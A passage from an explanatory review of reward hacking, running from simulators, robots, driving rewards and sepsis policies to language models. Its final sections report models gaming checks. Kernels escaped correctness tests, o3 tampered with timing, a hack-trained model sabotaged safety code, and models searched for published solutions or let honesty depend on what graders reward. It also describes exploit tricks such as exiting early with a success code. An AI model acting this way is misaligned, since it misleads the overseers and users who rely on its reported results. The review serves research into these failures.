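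How severe the failure appears depends on how heavily the true reward weights political cost. In a later experiment with this environment, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses a proxy with a weight of 10 on infections, 0.1 on keeping restrictions light and 0.01 on changing them smoothly. The true reward has the same terms plus political cost, also with a weight of 10. Political cost therefore counts as heavily as infections, so a policy that ignores it can lose a lot of true reward.

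In the glucose environment, the proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment for a patient who could not afford the safest plan. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for dangerously low blood sugar at $1,350. At those prices, extra insulin covers its cost only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. They found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall.

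A proxy reward based on the wrong concept can be harmless, as in the game Riverraid. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score, which comes mostly from destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better and survived much longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, and so earned a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting. The researchers had not planned this flaw, which resembles the physics exploits found in other simulators.

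### Later experiments in the same environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on three of these tasks again, five times each. They first trained a base policy to imitate reasonable behaviour: a standard model of human driving, lockdown strategies that included some real governments' choices, or an established controller for insulin. They then trained on the proxy, starting from this base policy. The table gives the median true reward, where closer to zero is better.

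| Task | Base policy | After training on the proxy | After training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In all three tasks, training on the proxy made a sensible policy much worse. Its loss of true reward rose to about 25 times the base policy's in traffic, 8 times in insulin dosing and 2.4 times in the epidemic. Training on the true reward improved every policy, so the tasks were not too hard to learn.

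These results agree with Pan and colleagues' finding that optimising such proxies can do serious harm, but they do not test whether larger networks do more harm, because each task used one network size. Laidlaw and colleagues also adjusted the training settings so that reward hacking would occur, since they wanted to test ways of preventing it. The table therefore shows how bad reward hacking can get, but gives little evidence of how often it would happen with settings chosen for another purpose.

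Their tests of how to prevent reward hacking offer a second way to look for sudden drops. They penalised the agent for straying from the situations that the base policy usually encountered, and repeated the training with penalties of different strengths. A weaker penalty lets the agent search more freely. With one version of the penalty, a single halving of its strength lowered the median true reward in traffic from −1,250 to −53,390. In the epidemic task, a single halving lowered it from −11.9 to −29.4, although results varied widely between runs. In the glucose task, the median fell more gradually as the penalty was weakened a hundredfold: −49, −62, −101, −182, −364, −498 and −577 thousand.

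The drop was therefore sudden in traffic and the epidemic but gradual in glucose, as Pan and colleagues also found when they varied network size. The match suggests that whether there will be a warning depends partly on the task, although weakening a penalty is not the same as making an agent more capable. In traffic, the threshold was not perfectly sharp. At one strength of a different version of the penalty, the median was a good −1,350, but the standard deviation across the five runs was about 30,000. At least three runs must have gone well while one or two did very badly, although the runs differed only in the random numbers used in training.

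Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe similar failures on the same three tasks in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their epidemic policy was cruder than the one Pan and colleagues reported, since it kept restrictions high even when infections were low. After correcting the proxy rewards using comparisons between pairs of runs, they trained the agents for longer than they had during the corrections. True reward held steady or improved in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but eventually fell in the glucose task. A reward that looks repaired after a certain amount of training may therefore not be safe to optimise further.

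Network size may also be an outdated measure of capability. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, had a language model write policies for these tasks as short Python programs, then revise them after seeing the results. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the programs earned more reward than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, within the training budget. In the epidemic task, the method needed less than a sixtieth as much simulated experience as PPO. The paper compared the methods on the reward that the model was asked to maximise, so the results don't establish whether this stronger search also leads to more hacking. But a person could notice a rule to stop on the ramp more easily in a short program than in a neural network.

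### Who decides what is true

Because the true reward in these experiments is a formula, researchers can measure exactly how much true reward a policy loses by pursuing the proxy. They can also change one thing at a time. Pan and colleagues report all nine proxies, including the four that larger networks did not exploit, which avoids the main weakness of the case reports, that they leave out uneventful runs.

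A formula labelled the true reward is not necessarily what people want. In the glucose experiments, Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true objective and health as the proxy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. A policy that spends freely on insulin to keep the patient healthy would therefore count as reward hacking in one paper and as a success in the other. Both experiments show that optimising one aim can damage another. Patients and doctors have to decide which aim deserves priority, because measurements in the simulator cannot determine it.

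The researchers also deliberately chose flawed proxies, so five failures out of nine cannot be used to estimate how often real rewards fail. The random environments of Karwowski and colleagues have the same limitation.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, come closer to studying flaws that were not introduced on purpose. They had a language model write reward functions for these tasks from a detailed description, which another model had produced from the code of the true reward. They then measured how closely the written and true rewards agreed in ranking 500 simulated runs, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

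The results depended on the goal. In traffic, the score was a perfect 1.00 when the true reward was average speed alone, but only 0.17 when it balanced speed against safe distances between cars. In glucose control, the score was 0.84 when the aim was to reduce cost and the risk of death, but 0.21 when it was to minimise health risks. Evidently, an honest attempt to write a reward can go badly wrong even with an unusually good description of the goal. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on these rewards, so the scores don't show how much harm the errors would do. The 500 runs also came from agents learning the true reward, so they probably included few of the strange behaviours that an agent trained on a bad proxy would discover.

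The tasks are realistic only by comparison with games. The simulated drivers follow a fixed formula and the simulated patient is a set of equations, but the main failures do not depend on errors in either. A real automated car could stop on a ramp, and a real insulin pump could give the doses that the policy chose. The simulations do not include anyone who would intervene. On a real road, drivers stuck behind a stationary car would complain within minutes, so that failure might not last long. A treatment policy that slightly favours lower cost over health could do harm for much longer before anyone noticed.

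## Evidence from robots, driving, medicine and engineering design

The results so far, even if correct, may not matter outside the laboratory. Real physics has no overflow errors, and real floors don't throw a body into the air when it lands at the wrong moment. A policy that relies on such faults stops working on a real machine, so its owners will probably notice before it does any harm.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that the bug is incidental and that the agent is exploiting a false assumption. They add that one common assumption, that the agent cannot affect the specification of its own task, is true in a sandboxed simulator but false in the real world. A real traffic system, for example, could satisfy its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. If they are right, an agent has more to exploit in the real world than in a simulator.

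Lambert's post on Interconnects, discussed earlier, supports part of the objection. Slow physical feedback protects robots from some exploits, but an agent that learns in the same software it will work in lacks that protection, so an exploit it learns during training keeps working afterward.

If the sceptic is right, optimisation aimed at real hardware and real data should fail in obvious ways or not at all.

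### A circuit that became a radio

The clearest counterexample is more than twenty years old. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. Ordinary designs use capacitors for the timing, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted a design without them. The search used digital evolution but no simulator. A computer set the switches on a circuit board to connect ten transistors, measured the output and gave the circuit a score:

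fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_target is 25 kHz and k is a constant. The computer took 20 readings of the frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest, so their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady signal. The term a is a shaping reward. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell used it to reward any output, even noise, and get the search started.

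Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The readings covered only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

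The experimenters had guarded against interference from the British mains by scoring circuits with a frequency of 60 Hz or less only on the strength of their output, so that the 50 Hz hum would not count as oscillation. They had not considered interference from the computers. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' argument well, because the physics was real and the false assumption was that any signal would come from the circuit itself.

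Even the working oscillators relied on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In a typical circuit, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulator could hardly have produced the radio, because its programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can reach the circuit. Dharna and colleagues conclude more broadly that anything able to influence the objective, including wiring, stray signals and people, can become part of the environment that a search exploits.

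The experiment also suggests that Lambert's argument depends on the speed of feedback, not on whether a system is physical. The computer could set up a new circuit in less than a millisecond, so the search could try designs far faster than a walking robot can try gaits.

The radio did no harm, because the researchers found the fault on the laboratory bench. They were also pleased with it, since they were interested in how new sensors evolve. But they found the fault with an oscilloscope, not from the score.

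### Gaits that fail on real robots

Evidence from robotics supports the sceptic's view better. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, attributes the gap between simulation and reality to differences in dynamics, sensing, motors and control, and overall system design. It also describes considerable successes after training in simulation, with four-legged robots crossing difficult terrain and drones beating human champions in races. A policy trained in an imperfect simulator therefore doesn't always depend on the simulator's imperfections.

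Most recent failures are easy to see. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested several training methods on a humanoid robot called TOCABI. With every method, the robot could walk on the laboratory's uneven and slippery floor without further training. The researchers then laid down a gym mat 6 cm thick, which gave way under the robot's feet. The robot fell on the mat with every policy trained using domain randomisation, the standard method of varying the simulator's settings during training. In a simulated test of the reality gap, the same method's success rate had dropped by only 4.6 percentage points. The mat differed from the disturbances in the simulated test, so a good result in that test was little guide to how the robot would cope on the mat.

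A visible failure can still be hard to correct. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) recorded a real robot's movements, adjusted the simulator until the simulated robot's movements had similar statistics, and trained the policy further there. On Digit, a commercial humanoid, the original policy failed outright at walking backwards. The recordings therefore contained too little backward walking to reveal the simulator's errors, and the retrained policies failed in the same way.

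These failures show that the simulators were inaccurate, but not that the policies had exploited the inaccuracy. A robot that falls on a soft mat may have fallen because the simulator didn't model soft surfaces. To demonstrate a physics exploit, researchers would have to show that the gait earned extra reward because of the error, as Sims could with the twitching swimmers.

*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) identifies a simulator error that a policy might exploit. The simulator misjudged the inertia of the linked rods in the robot's legs, and the error grew as the joints moved back and forth faster. A policy that learned to move its joints rapidly would therefore rely on the simulator where it was least accurate. The researchers had the robot walk five laps of a circle and compared its forward and turning speeds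 with those in simulation. This comparison measures the gap between simulated and real walking, but does not establish that training had increased it.

In all three studies, hardware tests revealed the failures before anyone relied on the robots for work, as the sceptic expects with physical failures. But tests catch such failures only if somebody runs them and they include a condition that exposes the problem, as the gym mat did.

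### Rewards that rank a crash above a parked car

A perfect simulator would close the reality gap but would not correct a bad reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a trip, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

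One of their checks needs no training. They calculated the return from a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and from one in which it stays parked. Any reasonable person would prefer the car to stay parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return.

One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. For a trip of 1 km, with the car reaching 60 km/h, the sums are:

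| Part of the reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance: 1 point per metre | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Increase in speed: 0.05 points per km/h | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Collision damage: up to −0.00002 points | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the lane or road: up to −2 points | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. An agent trained on this reward would still have a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash forfeits the points for the rest of the trip. But it would always earn more by driving than by staying parked, even if it were certain to crash.

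The other two rewards ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. One of them, for crossing a junction, takes off 0.01 points per time step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. A crash then comes to −10.1 points, waiting until time runs out to −1, and a successful crossing to 0.8. If a proportion p of attempts succeed, driving has a higher expected return than waiting when

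0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) > −1

This is true when p is above about 0.835, or roughly five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward favours driving even if the car has a collision every 110 metres. The stricter of the two rewards still favours driving with a collision about every kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

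The calculations use assumed speeds and distances and ignore discounting, although most of the agents trained with it. One of the seven rewards that failed was for a racing video game, where safety hardly matters. The main limitation is that the audit compares imagined trips, not the behaviour of trained cars. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published policies. The clearest exploit was mild. The racing cars kept to the middle of the track, as their reward encouraged, instead of taking the best line.

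Trial and error may explain why the policies were better than the rewards. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the agent drove acceptably. This would catch an obvious loophole, but only if it appeared with the algorithm and length of training used in the tests. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer.

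At least 13 of the 19 papers also used reward shaping, rewarding or penalising a style of driving instead of its results. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. None of the eight shaping papers studied in detail separated these extra rewards from the true objective or discussed whether they might change the best policy. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later found that driving rewards were still often poorly formulated and took no account of the driving context.

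The harm in all these cases is inferred, since the rewards come from research papers and Knox and colleagues do not connect any of them to an accident. They also discuss a proxy in official use. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. A company could improve its figure by having its drivers intervene less often, but this would lead to more crashes because many disengagements prevent collisions.

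### Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

In medicine, a policy's faults may be much harder to see than a robot's fall. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy for choosing these doses.

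The AI Clinician learned from records of past treatment, an approach called offline reinforcement learning, because nobody could let an untrained agent experiment on patients. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) repeated the work using the original code and records of 20,090 intensive-care admissions. The program divides each stay into four-hour steps and sorts the patient's condition at each step into one of 750 groups. An action is one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The program estimates from the records how patients in each group respond to each action, then computes the policy that does best under those estimates.

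This reward is much closer to the true objective than a game score or a measure of speed, but it is not identical. For example, Ji and colleagues examined the records of a patient with advanced lung cancer, for whom the aim of care eventually became comfort instead of survival. Most of the problems, however, came from the estimates.

Another patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in that group a small amount of fluid and no vasopressors. The learned policy recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor, which Ji and colleagues thought would probably have increased the risk of fluid in the lungs. In the training records, 148 of the 161 patients in that group who received the usual treatment survived, or 92 per cent. Only six had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. If the true survival rate for the recommended treatment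 were also 92 per cent, all six would survive about 60 per cent of the time, so their survival is almost no evidence that the treatment was better. The program ignored treatments with fewer than five cases in a group but otherwise took no account of the number of cases.

There were other such cases. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 groups in which doctors had least often chosen the policy's preferred treatment. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these groups, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100, including a large dose in 49.

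Other learned policies made the opposite error. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained policies on similar records and found that the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the usual treatments have poor results in the data. Almost none of these patients go untreated, so the data contain little evidence to contradict an optimistic estimate of how they would fare without treatment.

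The two errors probably have the same cause. Doctors rarely give large doses to patients who are doing well, and they rarely leave the sickest untreated. The policy favours these rare choices because estimates from few cases have the largest errors. This is the optimizer's curse described in the section on theory. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made a similar criticism of the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. As *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises it, rare actions with high but unreliable estimates could lead the method to recommend dangerous treatment for severely ill patients.

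The learned transition model also predicted recoveries that made no medical sense. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and monitor them before they leave intensive care. In the records, patients were still on vasopressors at the end of 4.9 per cent of the stays that resulted in discharge and survival. When Ji and colleagues simulated the learned policy, the figure was 52.8 per cent. The patient with lung cancer was still alive 90 days later in every simulation.

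Ji and colleagues traced part of this to how the program prepared the data. It cut every record off after 20 steps, or 80 hours, and treated the patient as having left at that point with whatever outcome eventually followed. Many of those patients were still receiving intensive treatment, so the model learned that a critically ill patient might leave at any moment and survive. Simulated stays were too short even under the doctors' own treatment, so the error could improve the policy's results without the policy having learned to exploit it.

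### How old records can flatter a new policy

Researchers could in principle catch bad recommendations by estimating how patients would have fared under the new policy, but the usual estimates have faults of their own. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Each patient's outcome is multiplied by

w = product over all steps of [π_new(a|s) / π_doctor(a|s)]

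where π(a|s) is the probability of giving treatment a to a patient in state s. If the new policy always recommends a single dose, the numerator is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise. One disagreement at any step therefore removes the patient from the estimate.

Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, but on average only 25 of them counted towards the estimate for the learned policy. Those 25 stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for patients overall. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients counted.

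Under one version of importance sampling, never treating anyone scored best. The score counted only patients who had received neither drug, and they had been less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that withholding treatment only from critical patients would also score misleadingly well. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so most of the patients who died would be excluded from the calculation.

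Estimates from a learned transition model are steadier but can be too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues used the same reward of ±100 with a discount factor of 0.95. At the actual death rate of 21 per cent and an average stay of 13 steps, the doctors' policy is worth about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30 points. If nobody died, it would be worth about 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was around 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave in about half the usual time. Comparing this estimate with the best possible result shows that it was implausibly high, like Feldt's perfect scores for stopping aircraft.

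More data would not remove every such error, because doctors act on things the records omit, such as how a patient looks, and these also affect survival. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) gives an abstract example, adapted here to medicine. Suppose 600 patients are mildly ill and 300 severely ill, but the records do not show which. A strong treatment cures half of the mild cases and a quarter of the severe ones, while a weak treatment cures a third and a sixth. The strong treatment is better for both groups, but doctors reserve it for severe cases.

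| Treatment | Cured in the records | Cured if all 900 patients received it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 75 of 300 (25%) | 375 (42%) |
| Weak | 200 of 600 (33%) | 250 (28%) |

An algorithm that learns from these records will choose the weak treatment, and more records of the same kind would only increase its confidence in that choice.

A simpler test has a similar fault. Some researchers plotted death rates against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Death rates were lowest where the two doses matched, which seemed to support the policy. Gottesman and colleagues found nearly the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the recommended doses were small, so the curve mainly showed that sicker patients die more often.

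The policies also depend on arbitrary choices. When Gottesman and colleagues regrouped patients' conditions from a different random starting point, the new policy recommended the same treatment as the old one only 26 per cent of the time. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that changing the reward, the length of a time step or the random seed could significantly change a sepsis policy.

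*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) says that the AI Clinician's apparent superiority over doctors was partly an artefact of the evaluation, and calls this "the standard reward-hacking problem in offline RL". By the definition used here, it is closer to model exploitation, because the reward for survival was mostly sound and the policy scored well under faulty estimates of treatment effects. The distinction affects the remedy, since a better reward would not have solved the problem of having only six patients in the sample.

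These studies tested policies on patient records, so no patient received a dose because a policy recommended it. Whether such policies would help or harm patients remains uncertain. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis therapy, notes a lack of studies that follow patients forward in time. In November 2026, *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* still warned that scores on a sepsis benchmark "are not clinical evidence" and that none of its own policies was fit for clinical use.

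The sceptic's argument is weakest in medicine. A poor sepsis policy would be harder to spot than a humanoid robot that cannot walk, because its doses would look plausible and the patients would already be likely to die. Doctors might need a large trial to notice the extra deaths, and meanwhile the policy could appear to save lives when evaluated on past patient records.

### Structures and molecules

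Engineers can usually build and test a design, a check that the sepsis researchers lacked. But they first search for good designs on a computer, often with finite-element analysis, which divides an object into small pieces and estimates how each piece deforms. The estimate depends on the shape of the pieces, and an optimiser can exploit that dependence.

When a real beam bends, its long edges curve. The edges of the simplest rectangular element stay straight, so it can follow the bend only by shearing, which takes extra force. The program therefore overestimates the beam's stiffness. For an element of length L and height h in pure bending, and a material that doesn't bulge sideways when squeezed, the computed stiffness is too high by a factor of

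1 + ½(L/h)²

A square element makes the beam look 1.5 times as stiff as it is, and an element four times as long as it is high makes the beam look nine times as stiff.

Suppose an optimiser has to find the thinnest beam that is as stiff as a real one 20 mm thick, using a single layer of elements 40 mm long. A beam's true stiffness is proportional to h³, where h is the thickness in millimetres, so the right answer is 20 mm. But the computed stiffness is proportional to h³ + 800h, which reaches the required 8,000 when h is only about 9.1 mm. The optimiser's design would appear to meet the requirement with less than half the material, but the finished beam would have about 9 per cent of the required stiffness.

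The beam example is hypothetical, and an engineer would normally find the mistake by repeating the calculation with smaller elements. Engineers have long known of a similar fault in programs that decide, element by element, where a part needs material. Calculations with simple elements overestimate the stiffness of a checkerboard of solid and empty squares, so the optimiser fills parts of the design with checkerboards. The pattern is obvious on a screen, and engineers have standard ways to suppress it. An error that produced a beam that looked normal but was slightly too thin would be harder to spot.

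In molecule design, one program proposes molecules and another predicts a useful property, such as how strongly each would bind to a protein. If the second program was trained on laboratory measurements, its predictions are likely to be least reliable for molecules unlike those measured. A search for the highest score will tend to find molecules whose predicted scores are too high, for the same reason that the sepsis policy favoured rare doses. The carbon search described earlier exploited a formula instead of a learned model, and its results were plainly impossible.

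A chemist has to make a molecule before anyone can take it, and a binding test would then reveal a false prediction, though some laboratory work would be wasted. But a molecule could bind exactly as predicted and still have a harmful property that the score left out, such as toxicity, which only a separate test would reveal.

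## Evidence from language models that write code and act as agents

A language model's policy chooses tokens, which are words or pieces of words, whereas the policies in the earlier sections steer a vehicle, move a limb or set a dose. The language model's state is everything written so far, including the user's request and the output of any program the model has run. The model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. Reinforcement learning then makes the responses that earn reward more likely, just as it does with a robot's movements.

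For code, the reward usually comes from a set of tests. Where no tests exist, developers often use a grader, a second model that scores answers against a reference solution or a list of requirements. For conversation, they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, the same method by which a simulated hand learned to look as if it was grasping. All of these are proxies. Tests cover only some inputs, for instance, so a program that recognises those inputs and prints stored answers scores as well as one that works. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from learning unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

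### Programs that finished too soon

A program that finishes its work sooner than the processor could is the nearest equivalent of a simulated cheetah running at 180 km/h. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU). It then used an evolutionary search to keep the fastest kernels that passed a check for correct answers. Sakana reported kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. Other programmers then ran some of the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a fault in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels escape the correctness check, and withdrew the claims.

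A kernel can pass such a check by doing nothing, as an invented example shows. The evaluation code computes the right answer with a trusted program, keeps a copy for comparison and releases the memory it used. When it runs the new kernel, the computer happens to reuse that memory for the kernel's output. If the kernel returns at once without writing anything, the right answer is still there, so the check passes and the timer records almost no time.

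Sakana's search did not change the language models themselves, so it was closer to Sims's evolving creatures than to reinforcement learning. But the speed score did the same job as a reward, and the hardware offers a way to catch the mistake. A GPU can do only so much arithmetic per second and move only so much data, so an honest kernel needs at least

t_min = max(bytes moved / memory bandwidth, operations / peak arithmetic rate)

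Adding two lists of a billion 4-byte numbers requires reading 8 gigabytes and writing 4, which takes at least 4 milliseconds on a processor that moves 3,000 gigabytes per second. If the standard program takes 5 milliseconds, no kernel can be more than 1.25 times as fast, and a report of a hundredfold speed-up must be wrong.

Nvidia's benchmark SOL-ExecBench (2026) compares a kernel's running time with a calculated minimum, instead of only with the time of an older program. A time below the minimum proves that something is wrong, but a time above it is only weak evidence that the kernel is correct, since a kernel that skips a tenth of the work can still run at a believable speed.

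METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports an example from the same kind of task in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to speed up a kernel, and o3 wrote code that kept the scoring program from timing it properly and looked up the answer that program had already computed. An evolutionary search finds a loophole by trying a great many programs, whereas a language model with access to the scoring code can read it and write the exploit on its first attempt.

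### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Unlike a boat-racing agent that has learned only to circle a lagoon, a language model uses the same network for every task, so training that teaches it to cheat on one task could change how it behaves on others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this possibility in an experiment published in November 2025.

The researchers took a pretrained language model and trained it further on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In one trick, the program exited early with the code that signals success, so the tests never finished. Meanwhile, the researchers tracked six measures of misbehaviour unrelated to passing those tests.

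The model learned to cheat, and all six measures rose at around the time successful hacks passed 2 per cent of episodes. In one evaluation, the researchers asked the model to work on code for a safety research project, and it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts, although they had not trained it to do this.

The documents alone did not increase misbehaviour, so reading about cheating was not the cause. The six scores also did not rise in a run on the same coding tasks with a penalty for hacking, so reinforcement learning on code was not the cause either. The effect still appeared when the researchers gave the hints in the prompt instead of in documents. The likely cause is therefore the rewarded cheating. The experiment doesn't show how often such cheating would arise by itself, because the researchers supplied the hints and chose tasks with known loopholes.

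The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with human ratings, using prompts that resembled conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. The effect also weakened when the training instructions permitted the cheating, which suggests that what the model learned depended on more than the rewarded action.

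### Learning tricks or learning the grader

A model that cheats may have learned a few specific tricks, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. These would have different consequences outside training, because a trick works only in situations that suit it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second disposition reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is neither necessary nor sufficient for reward hacking. A model might always mark difficult tests to be skipped out of habit, without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeker might never cheat as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

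The study, by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example from a late stage of training. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

A single answer like this could be a misunderstanding, and models are often suspicious of claims in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model took to be true by training it on synthetic articles and textbooks. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature of code, such as list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python), while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is then

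rate of the feature when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 90 per cent of its answers and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative if the model's answers favour the other party. The test needs an opposing party because a model given only the grader's preference might follow it as a guess at what would help the user.

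The researchers applied this to successive versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to widen as training went on. When they set two other parties against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed small and fairly flat. Training had therefore not made the model more obedient to authorities in general.

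The grader's supposed preferences also affected the model's honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the job without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. In both tests, the early version behaved much the same whatever the researchers had taught it about graders' preferences, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty.

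To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack. The grader gap for list comprehensions averaged 86 points for Redwood's version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original. Redwood's version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned to hack less deeply. The measure seems to track something real, but 33 points is already a large gap for a model that nobody had trained to hack, so a positive gap alone is not a sign of unusual cheating.

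The o3 result comes from a single run and from versions not meant for release, but it affects how every safety test should be interpreted. The boat behaved the same way whether or not anyone was watching. A reward-seeking model, however, will pass a test if it infers that the test rewards honesty, so passing doesn't distinguish it from an honest model.

### How often models cheat

Neither experiment measures how often models cheat on ordinary work. METR found that o3 hacked in about 30 per cent of runs on a set of research-engineering problems, but in less than 1 per cent of runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. The model could see how the scoring worked in the first set, which probably explains much of the difference.

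Asking the model not to hack did not reliably reduce hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists hacking rates for several versions of a prompt. The rate was 80 per cent with the original wording and 95 per cent when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the request helped.

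*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found more cheating than earlier audits had. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts, and each of the 1,518 records was checked individually. With the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Without those passes, the success rate was 26.1 per cent. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1 per cent with a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the records from a similar benchmark. The first figure is a share of passes only, but cheated passes still made up about 15 per cent of all runs with the basic prompt. The strictest prompt greatly reduced cheating overall, though four models cheated more under the stricter instructions.

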